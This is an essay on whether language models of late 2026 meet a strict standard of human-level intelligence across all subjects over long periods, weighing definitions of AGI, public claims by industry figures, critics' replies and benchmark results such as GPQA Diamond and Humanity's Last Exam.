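# Do Current Language Models Perform as Intelligently as Any Human, in Any Subject, over Long Periods?

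## What would a model have to do to meet the standard?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any intellectual work that people can do. Researchers and companies define it in dozens of ways, some much easier to satisfy than others. Under one demanding definition, a system reaches human level only if it performs as intelligently as any human, in any subject, over extended periods. This standard covers only cognitive work, so lacking a body doesn't disqualify a model. The candidates in late 2026 are language models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4.

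### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a neural network that its developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. On its own, it takes in text and produces more text. Its context window is the text it can use at one time. Anything outside the window, such as a conversation last month, can affect the answer only through training.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It acts through tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, and uses each result to choose its next action. The software around the model, called the harness, provides the tools, passes information to the model and controls what is kept from one step to the next. What it keeps matters a great deal once a job involves more text than the context window can hold.

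In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. The agent screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments were funding or designing, before those projects went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, produced the first issues, and worked out a marketing plan and prices. Work of this kind takes many passes through the loop of opening a page, reading it, noting what matters, and choosing the next page. This is an impressive start, but the deadline is a year away, and whether the business earns $20,000 depends on what happens after the launch.

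Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Without one, a score of 70% could be very good or very poor. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends testing people under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. It argues that existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons of this kind.

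The harness, which is the software around a model, also makes it harder to judge whether the model meets the standard. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people use. They concede the awkward consequence that a model then becomes more intelligent when someone writes a better harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

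### Three clauses and an unstated fourth

"Any human" can mean the average adult, a specialist in the subject, or the best person alive. In a subject that fewer than one adult in a hundred practises, a model could outscore 99% of adults and still know less than every practitioner. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing models with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits the ten general faculties they want to measure, such as attention, memory and reasoning, but it would be of little use for judging a model's knowledge of tax law or virology.

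*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human" cannot serve as a comparator at all, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. This seems too strong, since an evaluator can always name a comparator and measure it, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who writes "human level" without saying which humans. Access to tools remains a difficulty. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", leave open whether the people in a comparison may use AI tools themselves. They give the example of self-driving cars, where the sensible comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids. By the same reasoning, a model in 2026 should perhaps be compared with a specialist who already uses one.

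"Any subject" can mean most subjects or every one, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a definition near each end of that range. "High-level machine intelligence", a term common in surveys of experts, means a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. "Top human-Expert Dominating AI" means one that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Neither definition lists the subjects, and nobody could write a complete list. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) counts this among the main weaknesses of definitions based on breadth. Another is that "comparable to a competent human" has no fixed meaning from one task to the next. Some researchers use cognitive abilities instead of subjects, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did in 2025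 with a definition based on ten of them.

"Extended periods" can mean hours, weeks or years. It can also mean either the total time a model spends working or the time over which its tasks depend on one another. A year of unrelated one-hour questions is hardly more difficult than one such question, because no answer depends on an earlier one. A year with the same clients, or on the same experiment, is a different kind of work, in which later decisions depend on what happened months before.

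The clauses leave out reliability. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give wildly different results when it repeats a task, especially a complex one with many steps, so a single success doesn't show that a model can do the task reliably. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is general but doesn't yet perform well enough to count as AGI. They were responding to two writers who claimed in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGIs because of their range.

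With all four parts in place it is possible to state the standard exactly. Let *h* be the comparator, *S* the set of subjects, *T* the longest duration that counts and *p* the required reliability. A model meets the standard if, for every subject *s* in *S* and every duration *t* up to *T*,

Pr[ *q*(model, *s*, *t*) ≥ *q*(*h*, *s*, *t*) ] ≥ *p*

Here *q*(*h*, *s*, *t*) is the quality of the work that *h* produces on a task from subject *s* in time *t*, and *q*(model, *s*, *t*) is the quality of the model's work on the same task. The probability is taken over the tasks in the subject and repeated attempts at each. The time limit applies only to the person. Speed matters in practice, but it is a separate measure.

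The words "for every" in the formula rule out averaging. A model with superb marks in forty-nine subjects and poor ones in the fiftieth does not meet the standard, even though its mean score would be excellent. A *p* of 50% amounts to parity with *h*, because two equally good advisers who take on the same cases will each produce the better work about half the time, if ties are rare. A *p* of 95% therefore requires a model that is far better than *h*.

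People who demand reliability often mean instead a minimum quality that a competent person almost never falls below. Testing for that requires a fixed pass mark in place of *q*(*h*, *s*, *t*), because a model could beat the human adviser in seven cases out of ten and still, in one of the other three, file a return that no adviser would have signed.

### A tax adviser's hour, month and year

The work of a tax adviser shows what the standard would require in one subject. In an hour, she answers a client's question about selling a rented flat. In a month, she reorganises a family company, which involves reading the accounts, finding out what the owners want, comparing structures and drafting the papers. Over a year, she looks after a list of clients. She has to remember in November what one of them mentioned in February, notice that a change in the law has invalidated advice she gave in spring,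 and answer the tax office's letters about the previous year's return.

Now imagine a model whose work is at least as good as a person's in the following shares of cases. The figures are invented.

| Comparator (*h*) | One-hour question | One-month job | One-year practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 99% | 95% | 70% |
| Practising tax adviser | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Best tax adviser alive | 40% | 15% | 2% |

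Whether the same model performs at human level in tax depends on the choice of *h*, *T* and *p*. If *h* is a practising adviser, the model meets the standard when *T* is an hour and *p* is 80%. When *T* is a month, it fails at 80% but passes at 50%, and when *T* is a year, it fails at both. If *h* is the best adviser alive, it fails at every one of these settings. If *h* is the average adult, it fails only when *T* is a year and *p* is 80%.

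The average adult's row also falls from left to right because *t* gives the person time to learn. Somebody who knows no tax law will answer a question about it badly in an hour, but given a year, the same person can take a course, make mistakes and improve. A longer duration therefore makes the standard harder to meet, both because the model has to keep its work consistent for longer and because the person it is compared with gets better in the meantime.

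*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this sort of result, where the same system gets both a "yes" and a "no", as a defect in the concept of AGI that more evidence about capabilities won't correct. That is right when the term "AGI" is left undefined. Once someone specifies *h*, *S*, *T* and *p*, the disagreement is an ordinary one about measurement.

### t-AGI, Levels of AGI and OpenAI's charter

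In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo defined a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert is given time *t* per task. A one-second AGI has to beat experts at recognising objects or answering trivia, and a one-minute AGI at answering questions about a short passage. The tasks for a one-hour AGI include problem sets, diagnoses and legal opinions, and those for a one-day AGI include negotiating a business deal or becoming proficient with new software. The tasks for a one-month AGI include carrying out a plan such as founding a company, or making a new scientific discovery. A one-year AGI would have to beat experts at more or less everything.

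Ngo chose experts over laypeople because most people have almost no experience of most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or programming means little. He left the model's own time and computing power out of the definition because he thought a system that can do a task can usually do it with little of either. He guessed at the time that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. Researchers have since replaced such guesses with measured time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

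Duration may not be what makes work hard. One reader of Ngo's proposal compared two jobs that might each take a person a month. Summarising an enormous book divides easily into parts, but inventing a new type of laser sensor requires an engineer to develop a set of connected concepts that did not exist when the month began. The reader expected that language models would never manage this without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that tasks of equal length would not all become possible at once, but he expected them to become possible closer together than one would otherwise suppose. He stopped at a year because he thought people can almost always split longer projects, even a proof of Fermat's last theorem, into subtasks that do not require the full context. In mathematics, at least, finding the right way to split the problem is often the hard part.

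Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" treats how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers as independent measures, and leaves out time. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues grade performance in five levels above "No AI". An "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled human. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares the system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. That makes the comparator *h* far stronger than the representative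 sample proposed by Burnell and colleagues, although both proposals come from the same company and share several authors.

Generality has only two values in the scheme, narrow and general. Deep Blue, the chess computer, is Exceptional but narrow. To count as a Competent AGI, a system has to reach the level of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, competent at short essays and simple code but below that level at most other tasks. They declined to specify what share of tasks a general system must pass, saying only that it would be very high and probably not 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have criticised the two-way split and proposed five degrees of generality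 instead, the highest of which covers all human cognitive tasks in all domains. Only that degree corresponds to "any subject" in the strict sense.

The two schemes are reasonably compatible. Ngo's includes *t* and fixes *h* at most experts, while DeepMind's defines a range of levels for *h* but doesn't specify *t*. Combining them, a system could be an Expert AGI for tasks that take an hour and an Emerging AGI for tasks that take a month. Both definitions cover only "most" tasks, and neither specifies *p*.

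OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the other two definitions in one respect, since the system must work autonomously. It doesn't mention duration, but it implies long periods of work because much valuable work takes months. It is looser in other respects, since it doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform, and it weights subjects by what people pay for them. Morris and colleagues object that some tasks we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined economic value. They also object that the definition seems to require someone to deploy the system and realise that value, when the question is what the system could do. They equate OpenAI's threshold with Exceptional AGI on their own scale, two levels above the one that fits most academic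 definitions.

Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording of this clause from 2019 to its apparent end in April 2026. The Decoder, relaying a report in The Information, wrote that the two companies had added a financial test, which required the systems to be able to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI; a new agreement then required an independent expert panel to verify the claim (Fortune, 2025). A profit target is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how many subjects a system can handle or how long it can sustain its performance, and a company could reach it with one very successful narrow product.

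### One person or every specialist

No human meets the strictest reading of the standard. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, observes that very few people are equally good at all kinds of intelligence, if anyone could measure that. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. Some abilities may even come at the expense of others. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik gives the example of young children, who learn quickly and flexibly and, for much the same reason, are poor long-term planners. If failing in a single subject showed that a system lacked general intelligence, no person would have it either. Morris and colleagues accept this, which is why they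 do not insist on 100% of tasks.

The phrase "as intelligently as any human, in any subject" contains two claims, and the objection applies to only one of them. The first is that there is some person whom the model matches in every subject. The second is that the model matches every specialist in their own subject, such as a virologist in virology or a tax adviser in tax.

Matching one person is harder than it sounds. A language model will beat an ordinary accountant in hundreds of subjects she has never studied, such as virology. But to match her, it must also do accounting as well as she does, both over an hour and over a year, and it must match what she could learn if she took up something new. A capable person with enough time could learn any one subject, though not all of them. Some scholars, including four at UC San Diego whose case Johnson describes, think current models already qualify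 as AGI, and a comparison with individuals is the natural basis for that view.

To match every specialist, a model would need a range of expertise that only a group of people has, such as a university or a large firm. Nobody alive performs at the median of skilled adults in all four of law, medicine, engineering and accounting, so even Competent AGI, the second step of DeepMind's ladder, is beyond any individual if the tasks are professional ones. In Ngo's extension of his framework to groups, a "(t, n)-AGI" beats any *n* people who work together for time *t*. That standard is harder to meet than matching each specialist separately, because a team of specialists can do things that none of its members could do alone.

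The objection is a good reply to someone who argues that weakness in one part of a subject shows that models aren't intelligent. But it doesn't address whether a model could take over the desk work of a hospital or a research institute, where a specialist does each job and doesn't need to be able to do the others.

Either way, the claim concerns one model, so a developer's newest public model shouldn't get credit for what its other models did. OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, within days of its president's remarks about AGI and GPT-6 Astra. But AGI Society notes that a different and more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Even if a company's models could match every specialist between them, that wouldn't show that any one of them meets the standard.

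## Who says the standard has been met, and how good are their arguments?

The best-known argument that language models have reached human level compares them with individual people, not with every specialist at once. In the Nature essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) concluded that if individual humans have general intelligence, current models have it too. The four work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive made similar claims in September but argued for them much less.

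### The argument in Nature

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They reject four requirements that people tend to add. The system doesn't have to be perfect, since few experts have perfect knowledge even of their own field, or master everything, since no person does. It also doesn't have to work the way a brain does or surpass human beings. According to Johnson, who summarised the essay for the University of California, the remaining requirements are breadth across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and strong performance within each.

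Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first, named after the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In that test, a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at UC San Diego found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. The second tier, expert, requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman, requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models had reached the first two tiers by February 2026, and that the third is more than we ask of people.

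Chen and colleagues draw their conclusion from this evidence by inference to the best explanation. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single performance is conclusive, but as someone does well at more and more unrelated things, general intelligence becomes a better explanation than luck or a few memorised tricks. Chen and colleagues ask us to judge machines the same way.

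In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that the rule depends on what else we know. A large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. When a human gives those answers, part of our evidence is that a human brain produced them. He compared this with judging whether fruit in a grocery shop is real. A glance is usually enough, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing fakes.

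The look-up table is a weak objection to this standard. The standard concerns the quality of the work, so a table that somehow did a tax adviser's job for a year as well as she does would meet it. But Maudlin's point about background knowledge matters a great deal when someone uses a short performance to predict a long one.

Other critics object to the definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the essay, argues that the essay switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that the essay defines the target by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. He is right about the inconsistency, but it doesn't matter here because bodily skill isn't part of the standard.

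### Autonomy, learning and memory

Chen and colleagues concede that models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, because an Oracle of Delphi that did nothing but answer questions accurately would still be intelligent. Will Conner objected on Daily Nous that this example doesn't engage with the serious rival view that general intelligence includes forming new goals in response to new situations and pursuing them adaptively.

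Whoever is right about the word "intelligent", an oracle would be a poor tax adviser because it only answers what it is asked. It would answer the question about the rented flat perfectly, but it wouldn't warn the client when the law changed.

They answer the objection that models need far more data than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. This is true once both are masters, but after only a year of learning, the fast learner would play better. Learning speed matters here because the standard covers long periods, and so compares models with people who are learning on the job.

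They say that hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false, is becoming less common, and that humans also have false memories and assert them confidently. One commenter replied that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers are shaky, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Another, David Duffy, defended the essay's conclusion by comparing models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have great difficulty forming new memories. He thinks these patients still have general intelligence, and that a model that can't recall last week's conversation does too. He may be right, but someone with that condition would struggle to look after a list of clients for a year.

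So each of these replies may succeed as a defence of "general intelligence" without addressing whether models can perform this way "over long periods". Chen and colleagues also don't require universal mastery, which means they give up "any subject" in the strict sense and replace "any human" with a typical individual.

### From an examination to a year's work

As Johnson describes them, the first two tiers don't require any work that lasts for weeks. A Turing test takes minutes. A contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad works on six unrelated problems for nine hours over two days.

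Examinations are nonetheless good evidence about people. Almost everyone who passes the final examinations in medicine can also remember a patient from the week before, so a hospital can hire on the strength of the certificate. Researchers have to find out whether the two abilities also go together in language models.

Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on this. Let *E* be a pass in the examination and *L* the hypothesis that the system can do a month of connected work. Then

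Pr(*L* | *E*) / Pr(not *L* | *E*) = [Pr(*L*) / Pr(not *L*)] × [Pr(*E* | *L*) / Pr(*E* | not *L*)]

Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of systems that can do the month's work would pass, and 90% of systems that can't would also pass. The last factor is then about 1.06, and a pass raises the chance that the system can do the work from 50% to just over 51%. If only 5% of the systems that can't do the work would pass, a pass raises that chance from 50% to 95%. Adding more examinations of the same kind doesn't help much, because a system that can pass one without being able to work for a month can probably pass the others too.

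Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus make a related complaint in their published reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a letter to Nature. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that developers increasingly train for them, and that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In an experiment published in 1964, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen, which doesn't show that pigeons reason abstractly. In a more recent comparison, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges did. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans frequently withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway.

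This last finding does bear on performance, because an adviser who doesn't know when to stop and check will eventually do damage, even if her answers agree with everyone else's in routine cases.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models lack persistent goals, struggle with reasoning over long tasks, and depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes. They offer no measurements for these claims, which are the part of their case that matters most for sustained work. Most employees also do work that someone else assigns and checks, so dependence on people counts against the models only if the models need more help than a competent employee.

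Their economic evidence is weaker still. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and reports that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. But firms can be slow to adopt a capable system for reasons such as law, habit and cost.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press conference, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about now, and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. In the same post he promised 400,000 more of the processors Nvidia sells, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI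 has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution on the same day.

Neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society pointed out four days after Huang's post. Marcus made the same complaint about Huang within hours of the post. Both executives also profit if people believe them, although that doesn't make them wrong.

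In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, and he defined it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) noted that he didn't mention this definition in September. R&D World reports that he had in mind an agent whose app goes viral, reaches that value and then "kind of dies away", and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. Building Nvidia took people decades of decisions that depended on earlier ones. So the most enthusiastic of the claimants had conceded in March that agents couldn't do the kind of work that "extended periods" refers to. GPT-6 Astra may have changed his mind, but he hasn't said so.

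The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's. It found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and some of the proposed tests had never been tried on Astra. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. The available scores varied a lot. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete business procedures that involve several steps and applications. The AutomationBench score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, but Astra doesn't appear to match a competent office worker.

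The best evidence that Astra is flexible is its performance on ARC-AGI-3, where it usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call the model AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age (2026) that the benchmark measures one specific part of general intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for general intelligence because it is general.

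The dates are also difficult to reconcile. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the models of 2023 were already AGI. They compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could in principle run any program. If they were right, or if Chen and colleagues were right in February 2026, AGI can't have begun with the release of Astra in September. Brockman must mean something stronger by AGI, and he would have to define it before anyone could check his claim.

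### Ten tasks and a bet

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI systems can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. They describe four tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as at the limit of the most proficient humans. The tasks are as follows, in the order of their list.

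| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for new novels; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
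| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The system must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. A separate system for each task wouldn't count, but some tailoring is allowed, up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel of judges decides, and may take months.

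Marcus wrote in a post quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks by early September 2026. He is a party to the bet, and this was his impression, not a ruling by the judges. Some results from about that time or later come close. Astra's part in formalising the proposed Navier–Stokes proof required the same skill as the tenth task, but a footnote to the bet calls for 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video-game task, but its games are much simpler. In November an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out together with Claude, so the judges would have to decide how much of the work was his.

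Current models look well able to do some of the ordinary tasks, and it would be useful if someone tested them properly. Where a model hasn't been tested, the missing result shouldn't be counted as a failure.

The bet only partly matches the standard. A system must do eight of the ten tasks, and only six are ordinary or expert tasks, so it must also do at least two of the four that push the best humans to their limits. Probably no person alive could do eight. Ten tasks also can't represent "any subject". Still, the list gives weight to long work, which most other tests in this debate don't. One task is to write a prize-winning book, which takes a person months or years and has to stay consistent from the first chapter to the last.

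### A driving lesson

Elon Musk went further on 22 November 2026, writing that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. He was responding to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He didn't name a model or give specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that we still don't have level-5 self-driving cars, which can drive themselves in all conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while developers have billions of hours of training data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes replies from one user who said that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and another who said that the 17-year-old had 17 years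 of training before the first lesson.

LeCun's own figures support the second reply. In a 2025 debate with the Google researcher Adam Brown, described in The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI*, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as developers use to train the largest language models. At that rate, a 17-year-old has taken in more than four times as much. Comparing 20 hours with billions of hours therefore leaves out most of the teenager's learning.

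The part of his argument that holds up is that the teenager can apply all that experience to a new skill within 20 hours. This is relevant to any standard that gives the human time to learn. Driving is a poor example, though, because it is partly a physical skill and because the software in a driverless car isn't the model that worked on the Riemann hypothesis. A desk job that the model had never seen would be a better example.

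Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, argued Musk's side more fully. He thinks the proof shows that models have exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field, so a lack of raw intelligence no longer holds them back elsewhere. He adds, in a passage quoted by Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, that other fields have also required domain-specific knowledge, context and know-how. That is a large exception, because context and know-how are most of what an adviser gains in her first year with a client, and a model without them would do worse work than she does, however clever it was.

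### What Hassabis thinks is missing

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is close but hasn't arrived. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) lists the gaps he named in an April interview. Models don't update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new. They lose track of important information in long conversations and tasks. They solve hard mathematical problems but make basic logical mistakes, and they aren't consistent enough.

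The list fits the standard better than LeCun's example does. Learning and memory matter more as the work gets longer, and consistency means reliability, which the standard's three clauses leave out. The list also comes from someone whose company sells these models and who has no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults.

Chen and colleagues would answer that a system can be intelligent without learning quickly or avoiding mistakes. This is a point about the meaning of "intelligent", and Hassabis could accept it and keep his whole list. A more practical reply is that the harness can supply some of what the model lacks, for instance by keeping notes and returning them to the context window when needed. Testing would have to show whether notes are a good enough substitute for learning. Hassabis's list is also from April, and some items may have become less serious since.

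Hassabis has quickly shortened his forecast. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, in May 2026 he suggested about 2030 or possibly sooner, and by October he said two to three years. He admits that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, so the forecasts may not be purely scientific. Even the shortest one implies that the models of late 2026 don't meet the standard.

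Hassabis has also proposed a test. In the version reported in Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), an AI given only what was known up to 1901 would have to arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Passing would be excellent evidence of original thought. But the test compares AI with the best physicist of the century, which fits oddly with Hassabis's definition of AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that definition from the same interview.

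### Do the critics keep raising the bar?

The consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of this in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It points out that he helped to develop a definition of AGI but turned to the ten tasks when Huang made his claim, and that several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The definition Marcus helped to develop, in *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), covers ten abilities and uses a well-educated adult as its comparator.

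Marcus didn't raise a standard that Astra had just met. The bet is older than the definition, both are older than Astra, and he took the tasks from essays he published in 2023 and 2024. But he has two standards, one much harder than the other, and in September he used the harder one, which requires things a well-educated adult can't do, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

His record on particular weaknesses is worse. In January 2020 he published a series of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong and called for different approaches. Two years later GPT-3 could solve most of them. He then compiled fifteen new problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and a year later GPT-4 could solve most of those. He can fairly keep looking for new weaknesses, since a system may still lack an important ability. But the earlier lists turned out to show only that the models needed more training, so each new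 list is weaker evidence that the whole approach has failed.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, conversely, accuse the claimants of lowering the standard. They say that AGI originally meant robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that it has come to mean high benchmark scores or economically useful work. This accusation also has some merit. Huang's standard of a billion-dollar app is far below what researchers had in mind in 2007, when Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments.

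OpenAI's charter implied a demand for sustained work in 2018, and Ngo put it at the centre of his definition in 2023, so this demand, at least, isn't one that critics invented after the models had passed everything else.

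## How many subjects do the models master?

Breadth is the easiest part of the standard to test, because an examiner can ask a model questions from many subjects and count the correct answers. In late 2026, the best models beat specialists on some of these examinations but seem to fall short of specialists on the broadest one. They still get some picture questions wrong that most adults would find trivial.

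### Three examinations

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts wrote them at graduate level and tried to make them impossible to answer with a web search. According to CodeSOTA's *reasoning benchmarks*, people with a PhD get about 65% right in their own field, and experts from other fields get 34%. The highest model score on the site in April 2026 was 91.9%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists scores of 87% to 94% that companies reported for their own models. These scores are so close to the maximum that the test hardly distinguishes between the top models. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation.

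Humanity's Last Exam is much broader. Epoch AI, a research institute, counts more than 100 subjects in it, including medicine and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created the exam. Nearly 1,000 experts, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 questions. Scale Labs offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

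The organisers rejected questions that the models of the time could answer, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), so the first scores were bound to be low. OpenAI's o1 led at launch with 8.3%. The organisers thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the best score in mid-February 2026 was 48.4%. Live Science puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields.

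In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 knowledge questions and 500 reasoning questions. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both models get 78% of the reasoning questions right, but Opus gets only 58% of the knowledge questions right and Astra 50%. This is the opposite of the common view that models have memorised everything and understand little. A possible explanation is that thinking for longer can help a model work out a missing step in an argument, but not an obscure fact that it never learned.

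If the experts' 90% also holds for the refined questions, the best model is about 20 points behind people who answer only in their own subjects. It would presumably beat any one of those people across all the questions, since a classicist, for example, could answer few of the chemistry ones. Newer models may do better. These figures don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the company's new frontier model.

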